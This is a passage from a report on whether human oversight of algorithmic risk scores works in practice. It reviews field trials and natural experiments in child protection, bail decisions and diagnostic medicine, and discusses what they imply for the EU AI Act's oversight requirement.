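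Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error caused by an unreasonable workload is not really automation bias. The distinction makes no difference to a person wrongly refused a benefit, but it affects the remedy. An agency whose reviewers have no time to read files needs more reviewers, and a course on cognitive bias won't help.

Managers could make staff check more or less carefully at work than in a study. Some expect careful checking, while others want files closed or dislike staff who contradict the system, as some Polish job counsellors feared. Employers can also set numerical limits. Australia's breast screening standards suggest calling back no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. Soh and colleagues considered whether these limits made readers more reluctant to call women back in the clinic than in the test. If so, readers should have raised more false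 alarms in the test, but they did not.

### Stakes, information and being observed

Study participants who face no consequences for a bad decision may not bother to check the AI's output, which would make oversight look worse than it is. But a real overseer may fear blame for overriding a system that turns out to have been right, while a survey participant can disagree with it without that risk. The lack of personal consequences can therefore bias results in either direction. In the Swiss surveys, where the decisions were hypothetical, respondents in most formats were much more willing to grant citizenship than voters had been.

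Missing case information usually makes oversight look worse. It probably did so in the Commission's hiring and lending experiment, which described each applicant by only six characteristics. Boone and colleagues report on a small study in which two doctors interpreted ultrasound images of 100 cancer patients. The doctors did worse in the research setting than in the clinic, but the gap narrowed once they received the patients' earlier information.

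More information can also mislead. In another study in the same review, doctors at a conference diagnosed five cases without knowing they were in a study. Two of the cases were identical except for deliberately misleading background information, and only 23% of the doctors gave both the same diagnosis. A study that leaves out a misleading police note or an alarming case history will therefore make overseers look better than they are.

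Volunteers who know that researchers are observing them will probably try harder than usual, so their results are likely to make oversight look more effective than it is. Soh and colleagues could not rule out this extra effort as a reason for the higher detection in their tests. The difference between studies and work may be smaller where an employer regularly audits its overseers' decisions, because those overseers also know that someone is checking.

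### The case for vignettes

Real decisions are also imperfect evidence. An army's records might show that officers approve strikes less often when an AI proposes them than when analysts do, but the reason may be that the AI proposes different kinds of target. A vignette can keep the target the same and change only the source of the intelligence. It can also randomly vary details that would be unethical to vary in real life, such as an asylum seeker's nationality or whether an officer receives false information about a building.

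The same is true of simulators. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated fire. Three-quarters did, but only a quarter made that mistake with a traditional checklist. No airline could run this experiment in the air, and it would take decades to observe enough real engine fires.

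In the Swiss study, the best survey format found the same pattern of discrimination against immigrants as the real votes, even though people have reason to hide their views on this subject and more than ten years separated the votes from the survey. That format looked less like the real ballot than the format that failed. This suggests that a study does not have to resemble the workplace in every detail, provided that it makes people think about the decision.

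Vignette studies are also quick, so lawmakers can learn from them before a duty takes effect, whereas a field trial needs an organisation willing to let researchers into its daily work.

### When a vignette result should count

A vignette result should count as evidence about a legal requirement when it concerns the direction of an effect, such as recruiters following biased recommendations more often when they are short of time. A specific figure, such as recruiters catching 40% of biased recommendations, should count only if someone has checked it against real decisions.

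Participants should come from the group that would do the job, and they should have the information a real overseer would use. The cases also need right answers, which the targeting experiment with Israeli personnel lacked.

The share of wrong outputs in a study should be realistic, but this is difficult when errors are rare. If a system errs 1% of the time, a participant who sees 12 cases has only an 11% chance of seeing any errors. A thousand participants would produce about 120 errors to analyse, but none of them would have had time to get used to errors being rare. It is more practical to randomly assign people to different error rates, give them long sessions and measure how quickly detection declines.

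A study that falls short of these conditions can still be informative if its flaws all bias the results in the same direction. Frequent errors, fresh participants and unlimited time make mistakes easy to catch. If participants had the facts they needed to spot the mistakes and still missed most of them, overseers with a full caseload are unlikely to do better. Good results in such a study are much weaker evidence of how overseers perform at work, because the easy conditions may explain them.

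A vignette begins with someone who already has the task, the time and the authority to disagree, so it can only provide evidence about whether people notice and correct errors. To learn whether a legal duty leads employers to provide that time and authority, researchers have to observe employers.

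## Child protection: a field trial and a software fault

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect, and they don't have the staff to visit every family. Some agencies use software that scores each child's risk, but leave people to decide which families to investigate. Two of these agencies have provided evidence from their everyday work. In Colorado, researchers ran a randomised field trial. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers saw wrong scores while deciding real cases because of a software fault.

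### How the Colorado teams worked

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, studied one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. A hotline worker there records what the caller alleges, and most reports go the next weekday morning to a team of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. The team reviews the allegation, looks up the family's history in several databases, and discusses the case until everyone agrees on whether to send an investigator. Teams sent one in about 30% of cases.

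The software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. The software based the score mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and took no account of the new allegation. Workers could look up nearly everything that went into the score, so the score saved them effort but gave them few new facts.

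Teams did not have to consult the score, though managers encouraged them to. It came with no recommendation, and training before the trial warned workers not to decide based on the score alone. For example, a child with no history might score low, but state law requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

Teams could see the scores only for randomly selected households. For the rest, the screen showed no score and teams worked as usual. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When scores were available, teams wrote them down for at least 73% of children. Grimon and Mills compared all children with available scores to all children without them, whether or not teams looked at the scores.

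### What changed for the children

The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records starting 30 days after the report. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into a harm index measured in standard deviations. The table shows the main results, with 95% intervals, and 90% intervals in the last two rows, calculated from the published standard errors.

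| Outcome per child | Without score | Change with score | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.050 | −0.091 to −0.009 | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −0.034 | −0.065 to −0.003 | −0.071 to 0.003 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 | −0.140 to 0.002 | −0.153 to 0.015 |
| Visits related to substance exposure | 0.079 | −0.034 | −0.064 to −0.004 | −0.069 to 0.001 |

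Injury admissions fell by 21%. The 90% interval runs from a 2% fall to a 39% fall, but the more usual 95% interval includes zero. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just significant at the 95% level. That fall is about a ninth of the difference in harm between children the agency placed in foster care during the trial and children it did not.

A benefit is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, also with 4,681 children, reported a 29% fall in injury admissions. Grimon and Mills registered the six hospital outcomes in advance but not the formula for combining them, and a simple count of distinct visits gives weaker evidence of a fall. The organisation running the software made randomisation errors that moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. On the least favourable assumption about those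 children, the fall in the index is 0.041 and no longer statistically significant.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families. The investigation rate was about 30% with or without the score, and the estimated difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of about four points either way. They also did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better in other ways. When teams could see the score, the children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm later, by 0.06 standard deviations. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score.

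Grimon and Mills suggest that having a summary of the family's history let teams concentrate on the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support for this, since they mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often when the score was available. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

Workers may defer little to such a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of recorded team discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, another Colorado county, where some teams could see a similar score. Teams noticed very high and very low scores but discounted those in the middle and those that contradicted their own view. They explained disagreements by pointing out that the software relied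 heavily on old records and had no information about the context. A high score led a team to change its decision in only two cases.

In the Colorado trial, children did better even though the teams didn't follow the score, which suggests that the software was useful to the teams. A regulator who saw only how often the teams agreed with the score might conclude that the software was useless.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

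### Black children

The Colorado teams investigated Black children far more often than other children, even at the same score. Among children with below-median scores, the gap without the software was 43 percentage points in the main regression, although the paper's text gives 60. With the software, the gap was about two points. If this result holds, it is an example of software reducing bias in human decisions.

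But only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups behind this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. The reduction was not statistically significant in the version of the analysis that Grimon and Mills registered in advance. Across all scores, the gap for Black children fell by 13 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 34 to a rise of 8. Grimon and Mills urge caution about these findings.

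### What the trial randomised

People made the decisions about every child in the trial, and chance determined only whether those people could see the score. The Northampton trial has the same design. Both trials therefore show whether the software helped the people making decisions, but they don't show whether those people improved on the software.

Testing the AI alone would have required a third group of children, whose cases were decided only by the score. Grimon and Mills could not include one for legal and practical reasons. State law requires evidence other than a score before an investigation can begin, and requires some allegations to be investigated however low the risk seems. They instead used the trial's data to estimate what the score would have achieved on its own.

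### Estimating what the score would have done alone

Their main method imagines a rule that investigates the children with the highest scores. It uses the children for whom teams had no score, and works like this:

1. Rank the children by score and select the top 30%, so that the rule investigates as many as the teams did.
2. Where the rule and the team agree, use what actually happened to the child.
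3. Where the team investigated but the rule would not have, assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
4. Where the rule would have investigated but the team did not, subtract an assumed benefit from the harm the child suffered, without going below zero hospital visits. Repeat this for a range of benefits.

The third step favours the rule, because it assumes that the rule can cancel investigations without harming the children. The result is meant to show the best the score could have done alone. Children still did slightly better under teams with the score than under this version of the rule, unless each investigation had an implausibly large benefit. The difference could easily be due to chance, but because the comparison favours the rule, even a tie is mildly encouraging for the teams.

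The estimate is a best case only if investigations do no harm. They can be intrusive and traumatic, and if some hurt children, a rule that cancelled those investigations would do better than the method allows. The method also assumes that every child benefits equally from an investigation, although the benefit presumably varies a lot.

In the paper's appendix, Grimon and Mills also tested a hypothetical rule that knew in advance which children would suffer most. It did better than teams with the score only if each investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, which is as large as the gap between children in foster care and other children. Since no real team has perfect foresight, either investigations do an enormous amount of good, or the teams helped children in ways the method leaves out, or the trial's measured benefit was partly luck. If luck contributed, it also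 made the teams look better than they should have in the comparison with the score alone.

The other method is to check whether teams should have relied a little more on the score. If an agency required an investigation for every child above some high score, the first children affected would be those scoring 20 whom teams had decided not to investigate. These children later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Grimon and Mills therefore expect little benefit from adding a compulsory rule when teams can already see the score.

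This reasoning depends on the assumption that later harm shows how much good an investigation would have done. It is also based on few children, and the difference between the two groups has a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. It covers only extra investigations of high-scoring children and leaves out whether teams should have dropped some investigations of low-scoring ones.

The evidence about who would be investigated is firmer because it doesn't depend on guessing what investigations achieve. If teams had followed the score alone, they would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the software did. The gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income would all have been wider than they were for teams with the score, though some of these estimates are imprecise. Human judgment therefore probably made investigation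 rates more equal, but whether that was also fairer depends on which of those children needed help.

Together, the estimates make it plausible, but don't establish, that the teams improved on this score. The teams also knew something the software didn't use, because its designers had kept the new allegation out of it. Overseers elsewhere may not have this advantage. A person who knows that a child has just reported a beating should sometimes be able to correct a score based on old records. It would be harder to improve on software that also used the caller's report.

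### How fragile such estimates are

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the accuracy of the Allegheny County tool on its own with that of workers who used it. They first found that the tool would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. The county then sent them better data and advised them to exclude different cases. After these changes, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. They concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

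Their finding about race still held after the correction. The tool alone would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The workers' rates were 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. But unlike the Colorado comparison, this one did not hold the number of investigations constant. The tool would have investigated more children of both races, so some of the wider gap may come from the choice of cut-off.

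*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reached a conclusion less favourable to human judgment. It studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation let teams see a risk score only in morning meetings. The score affected decisions modestly, and the effect faded over time. A rule that followed the score would have predicted removals to foster care better than the staff's decisions did.

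That comparison favours the software, because its developers had trained it to predict removals, while the staff had to decide whether an allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial. Still, the result shows how much the verdict depends on which outcome researchers count. The score looks better when they count removals, but teams with the score did at least as well when Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits.

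### The fault in Allegheny County

The Allegheny tool also accidentally produced direct evidence about errors. The county introduced it in August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. It gave each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating it.

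A fault, discovered some time later, had been feeding the tool false zeros for some facts about families, so the score on the screen was sometimes too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers had decided by the end of 2017. Most of the scores shown had been right or nearly right.

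| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Among families shown a middling score, workers were twice as likely to investigate those whose score should have been higher. Reports that should have been labelled "mandatory" led to an investigation about equally often regardless of the score shown, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

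The investigators' findings suggest that the workers were right. Among the investigated reports with scores of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate these cases only when the score was in the highest range. When a "mandatory" label was wrong, the share investigated was only nine percentage points lower, and workers still investigated most of the families. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from objecting, although they left a third of all labelled reports uninvestigated.

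If we treat the label as the system's output, workers rejected 43% of wrong labels and about a third of right ones. At those rates, they would correct more errors than they introduced only if about 40% or more of the labels were wrong. But an investigation may be the wrong decision even when the label is correct, for example because the agency visited the family a month earlier or because the allegation does not amount to abuse in law. The figures therefore measure how far workers responded to errors in the score, not how many good decisions they made.

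### Why the fault is such direct evidence

The software fault gave workers wrong scores without warning. A researcher who wanted to measure whether workers detect errors would do the same, but doing it deliberately to families reported for child abuse would be unethical. The workers were doing their normal jobs, with real children at risk, and had no reason to think that anyone was testing them. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores, so they knew which ones were wrong.

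The recalculation is a possible weakness because records change as a case develops, for instance when the agency identifies a different adult as the suspected abuser. If an investigation turned up new facts that raised the recalculated score, the decision to investigate would have made the original score look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe these changes affected scores much less than the fault did, but the changes could have exaggerated the result.

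It is also unclear whether workers noticed that the scores were wrong. Someone who ignored the score and read the file would make the same corrections without detecting an error. Workers did not ignore the tool altogether, since they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a "mandatory" label, up from 58% before its introduction. But they may have relied on it mainly when the file left them unsure.

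Whether the worker spotted the error or ignored the score makes no difference to the child in a particular case, but it matters for the system, because workers who ignore a bad score may never report it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the facts behind each score, which suggests that they did not discover it. Good decisions in individual cases are not enough to satisfy Article 14, which requires overseers to be able to detect malfunctions.

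### What made both settings favourable

Workers in both places had information that did not come from the software, because they had the caller's account and could read the family's records themselves. In Allegheny County, the correct facts were still in the database when the tool received false zeros. The professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment had no such source, and the AI Act does not require overseers to have one.

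The Colorado teams also decided together. One member could look up the records while others discussed the allegation, and a quarter of discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, but team size was not randomly assigned, and nobody compared teams with individuals. In Allegheny County, a single call worker made the decision, with a supervisor involved in some cases, so group discussion cannot explain the results there.

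Finally, the workers already knew how to do the job without a score. Those in Allegheny County had trained before the county introduced the tool, and the Colorado trial lasted only 17 months. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool is introduced will be as good at judging a file themselves. An agency could find out by comparing recruits with experienced staff on cases where the score later proved wrong. If the recruits corrected fewer of those scores, oversight that worked well in its first years could weaken as experienced staff retired.

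## Judges and risk scores

In the child protection trial, researchers could follow every child through hospital records, whether or not the agency had investigated. Bail decisions leave a less complete record. In much of the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial, and many judges see a risk score that predicts how the defendant would behave. They can override the score and often do. But a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary.

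### Errors that nobody can see

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American score, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag if the risk of a violent offence is high. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a type of release.

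A judge who relies on a risk score may release someone who then commits a crime, or detain someone who would have behaved well. The first mistake may appear in police records, but the second doesn't appear in any records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

The records of released defendants may not show what detained defendants with the same score would have done if released. A judge may have detained one man and released another because the first had threatened a witness, a fact the score left out. The two would then differ in risk despite their equal scores. For the same reason, nobody can simply count how many of a score's errors judges catch.

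### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Court officials called commissioners do the judge's job at first hearings there, choosing between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to leave jail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA in a randomly selected half of hearings.

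*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score changed decisions modestly. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of that difference consisted of defendants who instead had to pay bail of $500 or less.

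*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of its cases. Commissioners who saw the recommendation followed it 75.5% of the time, but those who did not see it made the decision it would have recommended 69.9% of the time. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. An organisation that reports how often its staff agree with a system's recommendations should also report how often they would have agreed without seeing them.

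Commissioners rejected harsh recommendations much more often than lenient ones. When the PSA recommended cash bail, they imposed it in 52% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 43% if they did not. When it recommended a signature bond, they imposed one in 89% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 85% if they did not.

None of this had a measurable effect on crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. Griffin and colleagues found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Their tentative explanations are that the PSA distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk defendants in Dane County, and that bail itself seemed to deter few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

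If that estimate is right, the trial had almost no chance of detecting a drop in crime. Even if the score had changed one decision in ten, and always for the better, it would have prevented misconduct in only about one case in 200. A commissioner could correct many bad recommendations without making anyone safer. Those corrections could still spare defendants from paying bail or waiting in jail, but the trial found no change in total jail time either.

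The county began providing the score for all eligible defendants in January 2020, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The final report on the results came four years later.

### Comparing three ways of deciding

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for comparing decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. They count cash bail as an error if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond as an error if the defendant misbehaves.

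The first comparison is between judges with and without the score. Take two random groups of 1,000 defendants, with these invented results:

- Without the score, judges give 750 people a signature bond. Of these, 150 misbehave and 600 do not.
- With the score, judges give 730 people a signature bond. Of these, 140 misbehave and 590 do not.

The score has prevented ten mistaken releases, but it has also added ten unnecessary bail decisions. We can work out the second figure without knowing how many people in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond, because randomisation makes that number about the same in both groups. If it is 700, judges imposed unnecessary bail on 100 people without the score and 110 with it. If it is 800, they imposed it on 200 and 210. The total number of errors is therefore unchanged. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in errors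 in the real data.

The score alone is harder to assess because it was never used alone to decide a case. But its recommendation is available for every defendant, so the researchers could compare it with the commissioners' decisions in the 943 cases where the commissioners did not see the score.

| Commissioner's decision | Score's recommendation | Cases | Which was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Both or neither |
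| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Both or neither |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | Observable |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | Not observable |

Only the last two rows affect the comparison. If 39 of the 195 people in the third row misbehaved, the score would have been right about them and wrong about the other 156, which is 117 more errors than the commissioners made. In the last row, the score would have made 89 fewer errors than the commissioners if everyone would have behaved well, and 89 more if everyone would have misbehaved. Overall, the score would have made between 28 and 206 more errors than the commissioners, however the people in the unobserved cases would have behaved.

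If 78 of the 195 had misbehaved, the range would run from 50 fewer errors to 128 more, so the data could not show whether there were fewer errors or more. The method therefore works best when people rarely disagree with the system in the direction that hides the outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range further by combining both halves of the trial and using defendants' characteristics.

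Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than commissioners did, with or without access to the score. Whether the PSA alone did worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, they calculated that commissioners without the score clearly did better than the PSA alone on violent crime if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, it has to be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those values the comparison is inconclusive, and the PSA alone did not clearly do better at any weighting they tried.

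This is one of the few results from real decisions in which overseers seem to improve on the system they oversee. But the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while commissioners imposed it on about 25%. A stricter decision-maker will usually impose more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants equally well. Part of the commissioners' advantage may therefore come from the PSA's cut-off being too strict for the county, and officials could have changed that cut-off without reviewing each case.

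### What the method assumes

Researchers can do the calculation without knowing why judges disagreed with the score, which is its great advantage over matching defendants on recorded facts. But the score must affect defendants only through the bail decision. Hearing the score mentioned in court could in principle also change how a defendant behaves, though probably not by much. For example, PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing at which the official announced that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

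A more serious problem is that the analysis ignores drug tests, monitoring and other conditions that commissioners could also order. If the score changed those conditions, it could affect defendants' behaviour even when the choice between bond and bail stayed the same. The analysis also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't change decisions in others. A commissioner who learned from the PSA to worry about a certain kind of record might also do so when no score was available, and the comparison would then understate the score's influence.

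The definition of an error also matters, because imposing cash bail on someone who would misbehave if released on a signature bond counts as correct even if the person pays and misbehaves anyway. If bail deters hardly anyone, many of the decisions counted as correct prevent no harm.

The method can also test software not used in the trial, if researchers can calculate what it would have recommended. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, a language model now well behind the best, and found that it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than commissioners did. A regulator could use the method to compare a new version of a system with the overseers' past decisions before anyone relies on the new version.

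### Sixty-two judges in one city

The Dane County comparison averages over decision-makers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how individual judges differ. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a locally developed score with a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

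A judge may override a risk score because they are more lenient in general or because they disagree about which defendants are dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues made an AI-alone comparison, setting the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

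Judges had jailed some of the people the algorithm would release, so it was unknown how those people would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from differences between judges. Defendants got whichever judge was on shift, so judges working at similar times saw similar mixes of cases. If a judge released nearly everyone below a given score, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of scores.

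They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

These figures depend heavily on the extended line. Without it, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume the best or the worst about everyone in jail. The line also implies, oddly, that judges were detaining the safer people. About 15.9% of released defendants misbehaved, but the estimate for all defendants, including those in jail, is only 14.7%. Since 83% were released, the detained defendants would have misbehaved only about 9% of the time. If the estimate were two points higher, which is within its margin of error, their rate would be about 21%.

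The main conclusion holds up better than this might suggest. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score, and tried both the best and worst assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also held for different kinds of misconduct. But the 90% figure has a standard error of about six points, so the share of judges who did better than the algorithm could plausibly be close to zero or above 20%.

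Research on other bail cases supports the general point, though its minimum estimate is lower. *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

The contrast with Dane County is smaller than it looks. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's strictness to match each judge, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA at its own stricter cut-off. The city's score also predicted misconduct well, whereas the PSA seems to have predicted it poorly in Dane County. Overseers can add more when the score is weak and its cut-off is badly chosen.

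### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode about as often as the others. Experience, party, gender, race, a law degree and having been a prosecutor did not predict performance either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was only just statistically significant. Testing eight characteristics gives roughly a one in three chance that at least one will appear significant by luck.

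Better and worse judges also used the facts in the algorithm in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used other information:

- The worse judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little.
- They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct, such as a perceived threat to the community.
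- After a case in which an unrelated defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points for the next few shifts. The better judges' rate barely moved.
- In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money.

Giving an overseer information that the system lacks therefore does not guarantee better decisions. The child protection workers in Allegheny County used the case file to make up for wrong scores, but most of these judges seem to have drawn the wrong conclusions from their extra information. The judges also had little time to learn more. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

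The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug treatment or no contact with a victim, and less often set money bail. Some of their advantage may therefore come from helping defendants behave well after release, which reduces harm but is a different skill from predicting who will behave well.

The group labels are rough because the researchers put a judge in the better group unless they were at least 90% sure that the judge did worse than the algorithm. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise.

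### Why judges follow a recommendation

Judges may follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous of a study by the economist Alex Albright, reports that Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores when the state added explicit recommendations for cases below a cut-off in June 2011. The change made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score.

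Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off. The likely reason is that judges expect less blame if someone they release commits a crime, because they can point out that the official tool recommended release. Unnecessary detention carries no such risk of blame because nobody can see that it was unnecessary.

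Albright's result shows that a rule about who takes the blame could change how often overseers agree with a system, even if they learn nothing new about its accuracy. The result does not establish whether the additional lenient decisions were right.

Elections have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. An auditor who sampled only the weeks before an election would overestimate how often these judges usually follow such recommendations.

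Since 2003, judges in Virginia have had a risk assessment at sentencing that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report findings by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that judges departed from its recommendations unevenly. An offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while Black offenders received longer sentences. Uneven departures are not always errors, because a sentence may legitimately reflect more than the risk of reoffending. But race is not a legitimate reason to depart, and a score that ignores race cannot prevent unequal treatment if judges set it aside more readily for one group.

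The assessment's influence also declined over time, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider reassuring for people who fear automation bias. But judges who gradually stop using a score ignore its good recommendations as well as its bad ones. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. That estimate assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so it does not solve the selective labels problem.

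### What an average hides

Suppose ten overseers each review 1,000 outputs from a system that gets 50 per 1,000 wrong. Nine of them leave 55 errors each and the tenth leaves 25. The total is 520 errors, compared with 500 from the system alone, so the average would count against oversight. But if only the tenth overseer could override the system, the total would be 475. The average could also favour oversight while most overseers were adding errors.

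A law that requires competent overseers, as the AI Act does, has to give employers a way to recognise them. Neither qualifications nor experience, which an inspector would naturally check, distinguished the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city, although a sample of 62 could have missed modest differences.

Measuring a judge's performance directly is slow. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the average judge decided about 610 cases and released about 510 people. If 16% of those released commit misconduct, chance alone can move the judge's rate by about three percentage points either way, which is more than the average loss of 2.4 points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about ten times as many cases, or more than 30 years at the same pace. Angelova and colleagues therefore report the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm and do not try to rank individuals.

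A regulator could do the same by requiring deployers to record who made each decision and to assign cases by rota, then estimating what proportion of overseers make results worse. It would need to repeat the estimate because overseers' use of a tool can change. Virginia's judges used the risk assessment less in later years than in the scheme's first years.

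## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

Medicine is a good place to measure what overseers achieve, because hospitals often find out whether a diagnosis was right, whereas courts never learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved. Women whom radiologists recall after a mammogram have further tests, and many of the cancers that radiologists miss are found later. Regulators also rely heavily on human oversight in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that official guidance rarely explains how to tell whether this oversight is working.

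In small experiments, doctors often accept wrong advice from an AI. But in the largest trial, radiologists who used AI found more cancers than radiologists who did not.

### An AI that got worse

A randomised experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice when an AI stops working. The blog post *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

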